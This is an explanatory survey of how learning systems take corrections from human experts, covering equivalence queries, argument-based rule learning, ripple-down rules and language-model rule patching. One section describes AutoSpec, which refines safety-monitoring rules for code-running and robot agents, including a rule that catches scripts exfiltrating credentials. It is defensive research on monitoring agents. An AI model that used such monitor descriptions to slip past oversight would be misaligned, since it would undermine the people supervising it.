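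Suppose each report has six yes-or-no features and the right rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. For each feature, the rule can require "yes", require "no" or ignore it. That gives 3⁶ = 729 rules. A learner that tried them in turn might need 728 counterexamples.

Majority voting is far quicker. The learner keeps all the rules that fit the counterexamples so far and proposes, for each possible case, the answer that most of them give. A counterexample shows that the majority was wrong about that case, so it eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. Halving 729 rules nine times, rounding down, leaves one, so the learner needs at most nine counterexamples.

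The disadvantage is that the majority's answers may not correspond to any hypothesis in the language. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, illustrate this with rankings. Imagine that the laboratory wants to learn the order in which to phone through three results, and only these orders are possible:

- potassium, sodium, glucose
- sodium, glucose, potassium
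- glucose, potassium, sodium

Two of the three orders put potassium before sodium, two put sodium before glucose, and two put glucose before potassium. The majority vote therefore forms a cycle that no technician could follow. Braverman and colleagues give this as one reason to restrict a learner to proposals in its own language.

For conjunctions, Angluin gives a method that keeps every proposal readable. The learner starts with the most specific rule, which requires each of the six features to be both "yes" and "no". No report can meet all 12 conditions, so the first counterexample has to be a report that needs a call. That report has one value for each feature, so it contradicts six of the conditions, and the learner deletes those. Each later counterexample is another report that the rule missed, and the learner deletes at least one of the remaining six conditions in response. The learner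 therefore needs at most 1 + 6 = 7 counterexamples. Angluin's own bound is 13, which is looser because it is based on deleting only one condition per counterexample.

Angluin also showed that this method gives the same answers as majority voting when the rules are conjunctions, so voting produces a readable rule here. Nine counterexamples is only the general guarantee for any set of 729 hypotheses. In other hypothesis languages, such as rankings, the expert may have to choose between fewer counterexamples and a readable proposal.

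A learner that starts from the most specific rule misses cases but raises no false alarms until it finds the right rule. That would suit a spam filter, but in the potassium example the laboratory could not use the intermediate rules, because they would leave patients in danger without a call.

Assuming that counterexamples are as unhelpful as possible can make a learner look much worse than it is. Suppose that exactly one of 100 reports needs a call, and each proposal names one report. An unhelpful expert can reply "not that one" 99 times. But a wrong proposal is wrong about only two reports, the one it names and the one that needs the call. If the expert picks one of these at random, she reveals the right report half the time, and the learner needs about two counterexamples on average.

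Braverman and colleagues prove a similar result for any "symmetric" choice of counterexample, meaning one that would stay the same if the proposal and the truth changed places. An expert who always gives the simplest case on which the two disagree meets this condition. The expected number of counterexamples then grows in proportion to the Littlestone dimension, which is the length of the longest series of yes-or-no questions about cases in which both answers remain possible whatever the earlier answers were. For the 100 reports it is one, since a "yes" about any report settles all the others. If an expert notices false alarms more readily than missed cases, her choices aren't symmetric, so the result may not apply.

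A user may mark an answer as wrong without giving the right one. If the only possible answers are "call" and "no call", marking one as wrong reveals the other. With *k* possible answers, the bound on the number of rounds rises by a factor of about *k* log *k*, so asking the user for the correct answer helps more as the number of possible answers grows.

### Checking that no counterexample is left

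An equivalence query also requires the expert to confirm a correct hypothesis, and Angluin doubted that a domain expert could reliably do this. The biochemist would have to know that the rule is right for every possible report, including kinds she has never seen. Six yes-or-no features give only 64 kinds of report, which she could check one by one, but 20 features give more than a million. In practice she can say only that she hasn't thought of a counterexample. She might have said the same of "call if potassium is high" if she hadn't thought of burst cells.

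Sammut met the same difficulty with Marvin, his early learning program. Its predecessor, CONFUCIUS, showed the trainer its hypothesis, so the trainer had to know the logical definition of the concept. Marvin instead constructed an example that fitted its hypothesis and asked the trainer whether the example belonged to the concept. That question was easier to answer, but no number of examples could establish that the hypothesis was correct. Sammut therefore assumed that Marvin already had every concept it needed, and showed that one example was then enough to tell a good hypothesis from a bad one. A hospital laboratory could not safely make that assumption, since some analysers don't even detect damaged samples.

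Angluin's substitute is to test each proposal on random cases whose right answers are known. If the proposal gets one wrong, the learner uses that case as its counterexample. If it gets them all right, the learner accepts the proposal. For the *i*-th proposal, the number of cases to check is

`(1/e) × (ln(1/d) + i × ln 2)`

rounded up. Here *e* is the error rate that the user is willing to tolerate, and *d* is the risk that the learner accepts a hypothesis with a higher error rate. If both are 5%, the first proposal needs 74 cases and the tenth needs 199.

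If a proposal is wrong on more than a fraction *e* of cases, a random case fails to expose it with probability less than 1 − *e*, and *q* independent cases all fail to expose it with probability less than (1 − *e*)^*q*. The formula makes *q* large enough that this probability is at most *d*/2^*i* for the *i*-th proposal. With *d* = 5%, that is 2.5% for the first proposal and 1.25% for the second, and the risks add up to no more than 5% however many proposals the learner makes. Later proposals need more cases because each new proposal is another chance for a bad hypothesis to pass by luck.

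The guarantee applies to the overall error rate, so a rule can pass the check and still have a rare but serious fault. A rule that misses a dangerous case once in every thousand reports would pass the 74-case check about 93% of the time. Reducing *e* to 0.1% would raise the first check to 3,689 cases, and someone would have to know the right answer to each. A biochemist who deliberately looks for damaged samples may find such a fault much sooner. But the formula doesn't cover cases she picks herself, and it assumes that the random cases come from the same mix of reports that the rule will be used on.

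### When every available rule fails

Sometimes no hypothesis in the learner's language is correct, and most learners then keep searching forever. In *Inductive Inference Machines That Can Refute Hypothesis Spaces*, Mukouchi and Arikawa (1993) asked when a learner can instead stop and report that nothing in its language fits the data.

Suppose the laboratory records only whether the potassium is high and whether the patient is on a ward. Reports C and D then look identical, since both show high potassium in a clinic patient, but D needs a call and C does not. No rule or set of rules based on those two facts can get both reports right, so together they refute the entire hypothesis space.

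A learner that receives both positive and negative examples can always discover that a finite hypothesis space is inadequate, because it can keep testing until no hypothesis remains. It can never do so for a space that contains every finite set of cases, because one hypothesis will always list exactly the positive cases seen so far and therefore fit the data. A learner that can memorise its examples in this way will never run out of hypotheses, even if its language cannot express the correct one.

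The main result of Mukouchi and Arikawa lies between these extremes. They proved that, for a class of length-restricted logic programs that work on strings, a learner can refute the space of all programs with at most *n* rules, for any fixed *n*. The learner needs negative examples as well as positive ones, since only very small spaces are refutable from positive examples alone. The limit on the number of rules matters because it stops the learner from adding a special rule for every exception. Limiting how many rules a learner may use can therefore make it more likely to report that no allowed set of rules fits the examples.

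Once the data have ruled out every model in a space, someone has to allow more rules or supply new vocabulary. But a mistaken reply, such as the biochemist's `prune`, can also make a search come up empty, so an empty search isn't always evidence against the language.

### AutoSpec: revising safety rules for software agents

A program can replace the expert in Angluin's exchange. Software engineers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. One component proposes a program, and another checks it against a specification and returns a counterexample if the check fails. The next proposal has to handle that counterexample and all the earlier ones. If the specification is complete and the checker can prove that a program meets it, the loop guarantees that the program is correct, which a human expert cannot do.

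AutoSpec (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method without a complete specification. It revises safety rules for agents, which are language models that run code or control robots. It checks the rules against traces, records of what an agent did, that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Passing this check therefore shows only that the rules are consistent with those labels.

AutoSpec starts with expert-written rules and a library of 16 to 24 yes-or-no conditions for each kind of agent. In each round, it runs the current rules on labelled traces and collects the unsafe traces they missed and the safe ones they flagged. ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, then searches for the smallest combination of conditions that holds in all the missed traces and in none of the wrongly flagged ones. AutoSpec uses these conditions to construct possible edits, which can add a condition to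 a rule, drop a condition, add an exception or add a new rule. It scores the edited rule sets on the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it improves on the current rules. Otherwise it stops.

A rule that flags every network call also flags harmless scripts that download software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The same rule misses scripts that send out stolen credentials by an indirect route. To catch such scripts, AutoSpec adds a second rule for actions that read credentials and contact an outside host.

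Unlike Popper, AutoSpec doesn't permanently exclude the hypotheses that a counterexample has refuted. It improves one set of rules step by step, so it can stop at a set that no single edit improves, even though a better set exists.

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 traces of agents running code and 100 traces of simulated household robots. All the labels were ready in advance, and no expert inspected or rejected a rule during the process. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

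| Method | Code | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert rules | 0.698 | 0.493 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.813 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec, main result | 0.980 | 0.933 |
| AutoSpec, unseen 30% of tasks | 0.957 | 0.842 |

The paper presents the main result as performance on held-out traces, but it reports identical scores for the traces that AutoSpec learned from, and the robot figures include all 52 unsafe traces in the collection. The last row is better evidence because AutoSpec learned from 70% of the tasks and Ma and colleagues tested it on the rest. In that test, AutoSpec still improved greatly on the original rules. Its score for robots was lower than the classifier's, although the two scores come from different tests.

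The code result may also overstate AutoSpec's performance. A language model generated the safe code traces from prompts designed to avoid triggering security conditions, and AutoSpec builds its rules from conditions of that kind. Real harmless code would probably trigger such conditions more often.

When Ma and colleagues replaced the ILP step with a simpler ranking of conditions, the score on the learning traces fell from 0.980 to 0.203 for code and from 0.933 to 0.758 for robots. They also suggest that the mistakes remaining when AutoSpec stops can show people where the library needs a new condition.

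## Adding the expert's concepts, arguments and constraints

A counterexample helps a learner choose among the rules it can already express. If all these rules are wrong, the expert has to supply something else, usually a new concept. She can also narrow the search by banning a variable, requiring a condition, or explaining why a particular case has its label.

### When the vocabulary is too small

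If the laboratory records only potassium and ward, the learner cannot tell report C from report D. Suppose 100 reports with high potassium arrive from clinic patients over a year. Thirty come from damaged samples and need no call, while the other 70 need one. Any rule based on those two fields gives all 100 the same answer, so the best rule is "call", which is wrong 30 times. The biochemist can submit all 30 as counterexamples, and more the next year, but if the mix of reports stays the same, the best available rule will still get 30% of these reports wrong.

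The concept "undamaged" separates the 70 from the 30. If the analyser already records a haemolysis index, the biochemist only has to write a definition:

`undamaged(R) :- haemolysis_index(R,H), H < 50.`

(The limit of 50 is invented.) If the analyser records no index, somebody has to start measuring it. Some learners build new terms out of old ones, but they can't build a term that depends on something outside the vocabulary, as Webb (1996) points out in *Integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition through direct interaction with domain experts*. Webb's program, The Knowledge Factory, lets an expert add an attribute at any stage and fills it in as "unknown" for every existing case. The laboratory would then have a haemolysis column with 100 blanks, and the old reports would be no more useful until somebody recovered the measurements.

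Webb also observes that experts often realise a vocabulary is inadequate only after trying to build a model with it. That is a good reason to let them add concepts during the loop as well as at the start.

### What each addition does to the search

With the conditions "high", "undamaged" and "ward", the learner has the eight possible rules described earlier. The biochemist's additions affect them differently:

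| Addition | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New concept | a definition of "undamaged" | raises the number of rules from four to eight |
| Banned variable | no rule may mention the ward | removes four rules |
| Banned combination | no rule may use both "high" and "ward" | removes two rules |
| Required condition | every rule must mention high potassium | removes four rules |
| Argument | A needs a call because its potassium is high and its sample is undamaged | removes no rule, but only two rules now count as explaining A |

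The learner can express the right rule, "high + undamaged", only after the expert adds the new concept. In the office-network study, the definition of beaconing likewise made the right rule available. Arguments and constraints help when more than one rule fits the data. For example, a constraint against using the ward eliminates the rival rule "high + ward" without report D.

Bans and requirements apply to every rule, so the biochemist has to be confident that they hold for every patient. She commits to much less when she gives an argument, because it concerns a single report.

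### How an argument restricts the rules

Martin Možina, Jure Žabkar and Ivan Bratko introduced argument-based machine learning in 2007. The expert attaches an argument to one training case, giving reasons why the case has its label or, in a negative argument, why it should not. The survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as experts giving the machine explanations as feedback.

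Their algorithm, ABCN2, extends an established rule learner called CN2. ABCN2 has a stricter definition of coverage: a rule covers a case with a positive argument only if the rule also contains the reasons in that argument. Report A meets the condition "high", but a rule with only that condition doesn't mention the sample, so it no longer counts as covering A. ABCN2 must find at least one rule that covers A. The biochemist can leave some details out. She might say "high", for example, and ABCN2 would work out the threshold from the data.

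The restriction applies only to report A. Možina (2018), in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a patient who has pneumonia. The system's explanation is that the patient is male and coughing, and the physician replies that the reason is a high temperature. The system must now mention high temperature when it explains this patient's diagnosis, but it could mention a low temperature for another patient with pneumonia. Možina allows this because people leave premises out of their arguments. The physician may know that fever is typical of only one type of pneumonia and not think to say so.

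Arguments also affect how much you can trust a rule's score. A learner that tries thousands of rules will find some that look accurate by luck. An argument with three reasons leaves fewer rules to try than an argument with one, so luck inflates the scores of its rules less. Možina (2009), in *Argument Based Machine Learning*, adds a correction for this effect to ABCN2.

### The refinement loop and the bad bishop

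Explaining every training case would take an expert too long, so argument-based learning includes a loop that picks the cases worth asking about. *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning* (Možina, Guid and colleagues, 2008) uses this loop to learn the chess concept of a "bad bishop", roughly a bishop obstructed by its own pawns. Chess players agree on the general idea but find it hard to define.

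Two strong players judged the bishop in 200 positions from real games and called 78 of them bad. ABCN2 learned from 100 positions, and the researchers kept the other 100 for testing. The starting vocabulary was the set of features that a chess program called Crafty uses to evaluate positions. With these features and no arguments, ABCN2 learned four rules that classified 72% of the test positions correctly. The first round of the loop then went as follows:

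1. The program found the training case that the current rules predicted worst. It was a good bishop that the rules had failed to recognise as good.
2. The program asked the players why this bishop was not bad. They answered that the pawns did not seriously restrict its movement.
3. The researchers translated the answer into the learner's vocabulary. Crafty's mobility feature counted every piece in the bishop's way, so they programmed a new one that counted only pawns. The argument became "improved mobility is high".
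4. ABCN2 learned again, and the program looked for a counterexample to the argument. This had to be a case with the opposite label that the new rules explained using the argument and predicted worse than before. It found a bad bishop with high mobility.
5. The program asked why one bishop was bad and the other was not. The players said that the bad one had more pawns on squares of its own colour, some of them in the centre. The researchers programmed a feature for such pawns and added it to the argument.

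The program found no further counterexample to the argument, and ABCN2 produced this rule:

`if improved_mobility >= 4 and bad_pawns <= 32 then not bad`

The rule covers 39 of the 100 training positions, all of which the players had labelled "not bad".

After eight rounds, the players had supplied seven arguments, the researchers had added five features, and accuracy on the test positions had reached 95%. Logistic regression, a decision-tree learner and ordinary CN2 also improved when given the new features, but none matched ABCN2. The new features therefore account for part of the gain and the arguments for the rest. The two players who explained the cases had also labelled them, so the 95% measures how well the rules reproduce their judgement.

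The learner did not acquire everything the players knew. For example, they defended one bishop because it and the queen together could create threats against the opponent's king. Expressing that reason would have required several very sophisticated features, so the program moved on to another counterexample.

In the 2009 dissertation, Možina reports that ABCN2 did better than CN2 in every experiment. However, each experiment needed an expert's time, and there were too few experiments for a valid statistical test.

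Later applications select cases differently. The worst-predicted case is often an outlier that nobody can explain, so Možina now prefers a typical misclassified one. Asking the expert to explain a case can also expose errors in the data. When the program prompted a physician to justify one patient's tremor diagnosis, the physician realised that the diagnosis had overlooked strong symptoms and changed it. But the expert sees only cases that the rules get wrong, and so never sees a prediction that is right for a bad reason. Možina had not found a good way to select such cases.

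### Banning a variable: readmission to intensive care

In *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning*, Yang (2024) tested a simpler kind of feedback on rules that predict which intensive-care patients will be readmitted within seven days of moving to an ordinary ward. The data came from Leiden University Medical Center in 2020, with 9,737 patients for training, 2,435 for testing and 550 variables. About 7% of patients returned. Yang's learner, TURS, produced five rules with an average of two conditions each. CN2 produced 851 rules from the same data and predicted less well.

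A physician can give feedback in one form only: remove this rule, because these variables are irrelevant. Yang chose a fixed form so that physicians could understand exactly what their feedback would do. The update then has two steps:

- TURS deletes the rule. Patients whom only that rule covered join those whom no rule covers, and TURS recalculates the risk for this group.
- TURS searches for the best replacement rule that does not use the rejected variables.

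The other rules keep their conditions. This would be harder to ensure in an ordered list, where each rule applies only to patients the earlier rules missed, so deleting one rule can change which patients the later ones cover.

One expert reviewed the five rules and objected to two. Yang tested each replacement for those rules separately. The original rule set had an ROC-AUC of 0.705. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen readmitted patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted, so random guessing scores 0.5.

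| | First objection | Second objection |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert disliked | the condition on platelet tests | a rule with only one condition |
| Original rule | at least two platelet tests in the first 24 hours, low urea, one particular specialty: 1.9% risk | very high white-cell count: 16.2% risk |
| Replacement | at least two white-cell tests in the first 24 hours, low urea, the same specialty: 1.9% risk | no C-reactive protein result in the last 24 hours: 3.0% risk |
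| New ROC-AUC | 0.706 | 0.704 |

Yang concludes that the update can follow an expert's feedback without reducing accuracy, and the scores support this for these two changes. But in the first, TURS replaced a count of platelet tests with a count of white-cell tests. If the physician thought that the number of early blood tests was irrelevant to readmission, the new rule has the same fault. Banning one variable leaves close substitutes available, so a better constraint would ban every variable that counts tests. That requires background knowledge about what the variables mean.

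The physician's second objection was that the rule had only one condition, which did not fit the permitted form. TURS treated the objection as a ban on the white-cell variable and returned another rule with a single condition. The original rule picked out 464 patients with more than twice the average risk, whereas the replacement picked out 839 patients with a low risk. Yang does not report asking the expert about either new rule. The chapter says that updates like these enhance physicians' trust, but the pilot did not measure trust.

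### Chemical knowledge in neural networks

Background knowledge can improve learners whose models people cannot read. Dash, Srinivasan and Baskar (2021), in *Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge into GNNs using Mode-Directed Inverse Entailment*, gave neural networks definitions of almost 100 chemical relations, such as functional groups and types of ring. The networks predicted whether compounds would inhibit the growth of cancer cells, across 73 datasets averaging about 3,000 compounds each.

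For each molecule, Aleph builds the bottom clause, and a program then turns this clause into a graph. Each fact in the clause has its own node, linked to nodes for the atoms and structures it mentions. Naphthalene, for instance, consists of two benzene rings that share two atoms, so its graph has a node for each ring, and both nodes link to the shared atoms. A graph neural network, which passes information between linked nodes, then trains on these graphs. Without the background knowledge, it would train on atoms and bonds alone.

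With the best of five versions of the network, the chemical knowledge improved accuracy on 63 of the 73 datasets, made no difference on nine and reduced it on one. It improved the other four versions on 59 to 61 datasets. Accuracy rose by 5–8%. Baskar and colleagues also report results for a multi-layer perceptron, a simpler network that takes a fixed list of numbers as input. The chemical knowledge improved its results on 71 of the 73 datasets and worsened them on two.

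These are strong results for prediction, but Baskar and colleagues note that a chemist can't understand the resulting models. The models take in concepts such as "benzene ring" but return only a yes-or-no prediction, with no reason that a chemist could dispute. Dash and colleagues leave explanations to future work. The knowledge was also added only once, before training, so the experiments do not test a loop in which chemists object and the network changes. Other methods attempt this, for example by penalising a network's explanations.

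Dash and colleagues also compared the graph network with a rule learner on seven older datasets for which carefully tuned rule-learning results were available. The network was more accurate on four and the rules on three, so a chemist could have used readable rules on these problems with little loss of accuracy.

### Two specialists and one list of rules

If an expert's knowledge shapes the result, a different expert might produce a different result. *What Should an LLM Know?* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) examines this in software configuration, where the task is to find good settings for a program after trying only 24 combinations. (Srinath Srinivasan is not the Ashwin Srinivasan who developed Aleph.) A language model proposes up to ten claims about how the settings affect performance. A specialist marks each claim as valid, invalid or unsure, or rewrites it, then answers follow-up questions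 by email. The language model uses the surviving claims to suggest four of the 24 combinations, and an ordinary optimiser selects most of the others.

Nine specialists reviewed 61 claims across eight tasks. They accepted 47, rewrote eight, were unsure about five and rejected one. The rejected claim was that a database's protection against page corruption should stay on after a related safeguard is switched off. The specialist said this made no sense.

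Two specialists started from the same claims about a simulation of how software teams prioritise requirements. The specialist with four years of experience accepted six claims and rewrote two, which gave eight rules. The one with 30 years accepted six and was unsure about two, which gave six rules. They disagreed, for example, on the claim that more changes to the requirements raise costs and leave teams idle. The more experienced specialist accepted it as written, while the other replied that the effect depended on the size of the change.

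The two rule sets led to different first suggestions but the same median distance from the ideal, 0.1239. The language model without reviewed rules scored 0.1648. This is encouraging for anyone who can consult only one specialist, but it comes from one pair of rule sets on one task. The optimiser chose 16 more combinations after the language model's suggestions, which may have erased differences between the rule sets. A learner that made decisions directly from the rules would have no later stage to correct them.

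The benefit of the review is also uncertain. The method with expert review was among the statistically best on seven of the eight tasks, but so was EZR, a simple optimiser that uses neither a language model nor an expert. The reviewed rules did give a better median result than EZR on seven tasks and tied on the other.

### Cost and blind spots

Each specialist in the configuration study exchanged six to ten emails over five to 17 days. Most replies were one to three lines long, although the first could be as long as 19. Srinivasan and Menzies didn't record how many minutes the specialists worked, so the effort is unknown. For comparison, they note that knowledge engineers in the 1980s expected five to ten rules per expert per day. Once the specialist has approved the rules, later runs can reuse them.

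The bishop study needed only seven arguments, but somebody also had to program five new features. Možina assumes that a knowledge engineer will sit between the expert and the learner, because some of the steps would be hard to automate. Webb designed The Knowledge Factory to work without a knowledge engineer. Its rules are simple lists of conditions, and in informal trials, doctors and financial analysts had no difficulty reading or writing them. But one rule cannot use another's conclusion, so an expert could not enter the three-step chain from a high reading to a telephone call as separate rules.

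An expert's knowledge can also be wrong or incomplete. Webb warns of social biases, such as racism and sexism, and of habits from training, when a teacher told the expert to consider only certain factors. A learner working from data alone may find a pattern that such an expert would overlook, but the expert's constraints can remove it.

Suppose the biochemist bans the ward variable because a patient's location shouldn't affect a potassium result. She doesn't know that samples from the clinic spend hours in a courier's van, where potassium leaks out of the cells without bursting them. The haemolysis index stays low, so these samples count as undamaged. Location is the only clue in the records that the readings are too high, and her ban prevents any rule from using it. Možina found that even random arguments did not make ABCN2 less accurate, but each argument restricts the explanation of only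 one case, while her ban applies to every case.

Reviewing a machine's list of rules has a related weakness. The specialists in the configuration study accepted or rewrote 55 claims and finished with 56 rules, so the follow-up questions added only one. If the language model had left out an important relationship, the specialists would probably have left it out too.

Webb's program lets experts say how sure they are of a rule. The learner leaves rules marked as high quality alone but may revise those marked as intermediate. To check variables that an expert wants to include, Yang suggests finding the best rule that uses them and seeing whether it scores worse than the learner's own choice. The same comparison would work when an expert wants to ban a variable. The biochemist could run the learner with and without the ward variable, and if the rules that use it predict much better, she would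 have reason to find out what happens to samples from the clinic.

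## Repairing a rule set one case at a time

An expert can also repair a rule set without a new search. In ripple-down rules, a method from around 1990, the expert rejects the conclusion about one case and names a feature that makes this case different. The program adds an exception based on that feature and leaves every existing rule unchanged. Language models can now write and patch rules too, but their patches may change rules that nobody complained about, so these systems need to test each patch before accepting it.

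### How an exception works

A ripple-down rule system stores each rule with the case that led someone to write it. Suppose the laboratory starts with the default conclusion "no call" and stores report B with it. When report A arrives, the biochemist rejects "no call" and names the feature that separates A from B, high potassium. The program then adds the rule "call if potassium is high" and stores A with it.

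Report C, the damaged sample from the clinic, leads to the first exception:

1. The program shows the conclusion "call" and the rule that produced it.
2. The biochemist rejects the conclusion and enters "no call".
3. The program compares C with A, the case stored with that rule. C has a damaged sample and a clinic patient, while A has an undamaged sample and a ward patient.
4. She chooses "the sample is damaged" as the difference that matters.
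5. The program attaches the exception under the potassium rule and stores C with it.

Later, report E arrives from a ward patient with kidney failure. The sample is damaged and the reading is 7.4. The program concludes "no call" because of the new exception, but failing kidneys remove too little potassium, so the biochemist thinks the danger may be real. She rejects the conclusion and compares E with C. This time she names kidney failure, and the program attaches a second exception under the first:

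```
no call                                        [B]
  if potassium is high: call                   [A]
    except if sample is damaged: no call       [C]
      except if kidney failure: call           [E]
```

The next table follows five reports through the repairs, with wrong decisions in bold. Report D is for the clinic patient with a sound sample and a reading of 6.5.

| Report | Potassium rule alone | After the first exception | After the second |
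|---|---|---|---|
| A | call | call | call |
| B | no call | no call | no call |
| C | **call** | no call | no call |
| D | call | call | call |
| E | call | **no call** | call |

### Which earlier decisions are safe

*Paul Compton's home page* describes the aim as changing a system without making it worse at what it could already do. Compton, an emeritus professor at the University of New South Wales, has worked on the method for most of the past 30 years.

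For stored cases, the structure guarantees this, because the program consults an exception only for reports that reach it. Report B never reaches the exception for damaged samples because its potassium is normal. Report A does reach it, but the biochemist had to name a feature that C has and A lacks, so the exception can't apply to A. The same check is enough however large the tree grows. Each stored case ends at its own rule, so only one stored case can reach a new exception, and the expert has just told the program how the new case differs from that one.

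Other past cases have no such protection. In the table, the potassium rule alone gave the right conclusion for report E, and the first exception changed it to a wrong one. If E had arrived before C, the biochemist would have accepted "call", and the program would have stored nothing. Her exception for C would then have reversed a correct decision without warning. A laboratory can find such reversals by keeping its old reports, running them all through the changed tree and checking those whose conclusions change.

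The comparison with a stored case doesn't check whether her reason is right either. If she had told the program that C needs no call because the patient was at a clinic, it would have accepted that reason, because it also separates C from A. Report D would then no longer have gotten a call.

In 1990, Compton and Jansen argued on philosophical grounds for tying each reason to a case. According to the annotated reading list *Ripple Down Rules*, they held that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion and instead justify it in a particular context. The biochemist's "because the sample is damaged" is a good answer to "why is C different from A?" but a poor general rule, as report E showed. Ripple-down rules therefore apply her answer only in the context where she gave it.

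An exception based on one case may apply to later cases that look quite unlike it. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues tried a simple warning, in which the program records the range of values among the cases that have followed each path through the rules and alerts the user when a new case falls outside that range. If C were the only report to have reached the exception for damaged samples, a damaged sample with a reading of 7.4 would trigger a warning, because C's reading was 5.9. The biochemist would then have had a reason to look at report E before the laboratory decided against a call.

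### PEIRS and its commercial successor

PEIRS, the pathologists' aid whose users fixed most of its vocabulary at the start, was the first ripple-down system in clinical use. It added interpretive comments to chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. Baskar and colleagues, who recast its exchanges as tagged messages, give the following figures and credit them to a 1993 paper by Edwards and colleagues, the team that built it:

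- PEIRS began with about 200 rules.
- It had 950 after about 120 working days. A pathologist with no programming background added the new ones by correcting its conclusions.
- It was right in both its conclusion and its explanation about 92% of the time.
- It interpreted about 500 reports a day.

At about six rules per working day, the pathologist would have needed about 160 working days to add 950 rules. PEIRS reached that total after nine months of operation, or about 190 working days, so the pathologist may have added rules on only some of those days.

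The 92% is stricter than ordinary accuracy because a correct comment with a wrong reason counts as a failure. At 500 reports a day, the other 8% would be about 40 reports, which is manageable if a pathologist reads every report but worrying if nobody does.

*Artificial Intelligence Systems in Routine Clinical Use*, a later catalogue of medical systems, gives a different daily total. In its October 1995 entry, PEIRS commented on about 100 reports a day. Both figures could be right if PEIRS examined 500 reports a day and only 100 needed a comment, but neither source explains the difference. According to the catalogue, PEIRS entered service in May 1991, grew to more than 2,300 rules (Compton gives 2,000) and went out of use in 1994 while the hospital installed a new information system.

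Pacific Knowledge Systems, later acquired by Beamtree, turned the technique into a commercial product. Baskar and colleagues, drawing on a 2013 paper by Compton, describe one system that by then had about 3,000 rules and had interpreted biochemistry reports for about seven million patients over nine years. The system stayed in use until October 2022, by which time it was interpreting about 8,000 reports a day, 16 times as many as PEIRS.

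The later figures rest on data from the seller (Lindsay Peters of Beamtree) and the inventor (Compton). They are good evidence that people can maintain thousands of exceptions for about 18 years. Baskar and colleagues give no error rate for this system, so its long use doesn't show that it was at least as accurate as PEIRS.

The product contains no medical knowledge. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *Knowledge Builder User Guide Ver 8.2* (2021) makes each client's own experts responsible for the criteria the product applies. An exception added at one laboratory, whether correct or mistaken, therefore has no effect at another.

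### What local repair costs

The biochemist may have to make the same correction several times. Suppose the laboratory also phones doctors when a patient's potassium has risen sharply since the previous day, even if it is still in the normal range. Burst cells can also cause a false rise, but the exception for damaged samples applies only to the rule for high potassium, so she has to add another to the rule for sharp rises. In Aleph, one constraint against calls about damaged samples would have covered both rules.

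An exception also covers only the feature she named. The clinic samples that leaked potassium in the courier's van had no burst cells, so "damaged" doesn't apply to them. A person who understood the first exception might guess that a long journey could have a similar effect. The program can't make that connection, so the biochemist must wait until it gets such a sample wrong and then correct it.

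A more specific problem with PEIRS was that it could give each report only one conclusion. A report with high potassium and an abnormal thyroid result needs two comments, so someone had to write a combined conclusion and repeat the thyroid rules underneath the potassium ones. Ten comments that can each apply or not have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Compton calls this restriction the system's main limitation. In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton describe a version that can give several independent conclusions, so ten comments need only ten sets of rules. They evaluated it with simulated experts, which can show how a rule set grows but not whether real experts name good features.

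Lastly, an exception can only narrow the rule above it. If the laboratory's rule had been "call if potassium is high and the patient is on a ward", it would miss clinic patients, and the sensible repair would be to delete the ward condition. A ripple-down tree instead keeps that rule and adds another for clinic patients.

*A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) describes RulesLearner, a tool that displays machine-learned rules for classifying sentences in contracts and lets engineers edit them directly. When an engineer drops a condition, the tool immediately shows the new scores and examples of the extra sentences that the broader rule matches. Four engineers used it to select and edit rules learned from IBM's contracts. Within half an hour, each had a rule set that scored higher than a neural network on contracts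 from other companies. They also did better on average than the engineers who wrote rules from scratch, but there were only two engineers in that group.

With RulesLearner, the engineer decides whether an edit is worth its side effects. Edits to a ripple-down tree have fewer side effects, but the biochemist can't make the broader repair.

### RuleChef: patches from a language model

Kovács and colleagues tested RuleChef, their system for writing text-matching rules, on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to find personal details, such as names, dates and case numbers, so that they could be removed. RuleChef uses a language model only while learning the rules, which then run without it in under a millisecond per document.

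For each type of detail, the language model receives a task description, examples, and counterexamples from other types, and writes a first set of rules. RuleChef throws out any pattern that has faulty syntax or matches arbitrary text. It then runs the remaining rules on labelled passages.

There can be thousands of failures at this point, too many for one prompt, so RuleChef groups them. A rule may have missed a detail, marked text that isn't a detail, or given a detail the wrong type. One group contained 84 missed case numbers, including "nos. 6210/73 and 6877/75". The prompt gives the language model the current rules with their scores, how common each kind of failure is, and a few examples of each. The model can then add a rule, change one, or replace a broad rule with narrower ones.

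RuleChef tests each patch on passages that the language model has not seen. It keeps the patch if the F1 score there doesn't fall, or if precision, the share of matches that are correct, goes up. The second condition can let through a patch that misses more details, which is questionable for anonymisation because a missed name can reveal who someone is. On the benchmark's 127 full test judgments, the final 22 rules missed 17% of the details that identify a person directly.

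The next table shows F1 scores for successive versions of RuleChef. Fixed-format details are dates, quantities and codes such as case numbers. The other details include names, places and organisations.

| Version | Fixed-format | Other | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no patches | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| With patches | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| With patches and the held-out test | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
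| With a language model directing three rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
| With a language model directing eight rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

Untested patches helped with names and places but lowered the score on fixed-format details by 11 points, where the first rules were already fairly good. With the held-out test, the fixed-format score rose by 20 points. Each row is a single run, and repeated runs vary by about three points either way, so the small differences among the last three fixed-format scores mean little, but the 20-point gain is much too large to come from that variation. It is the best evidence in the paper that a language model's patches need an independent check.

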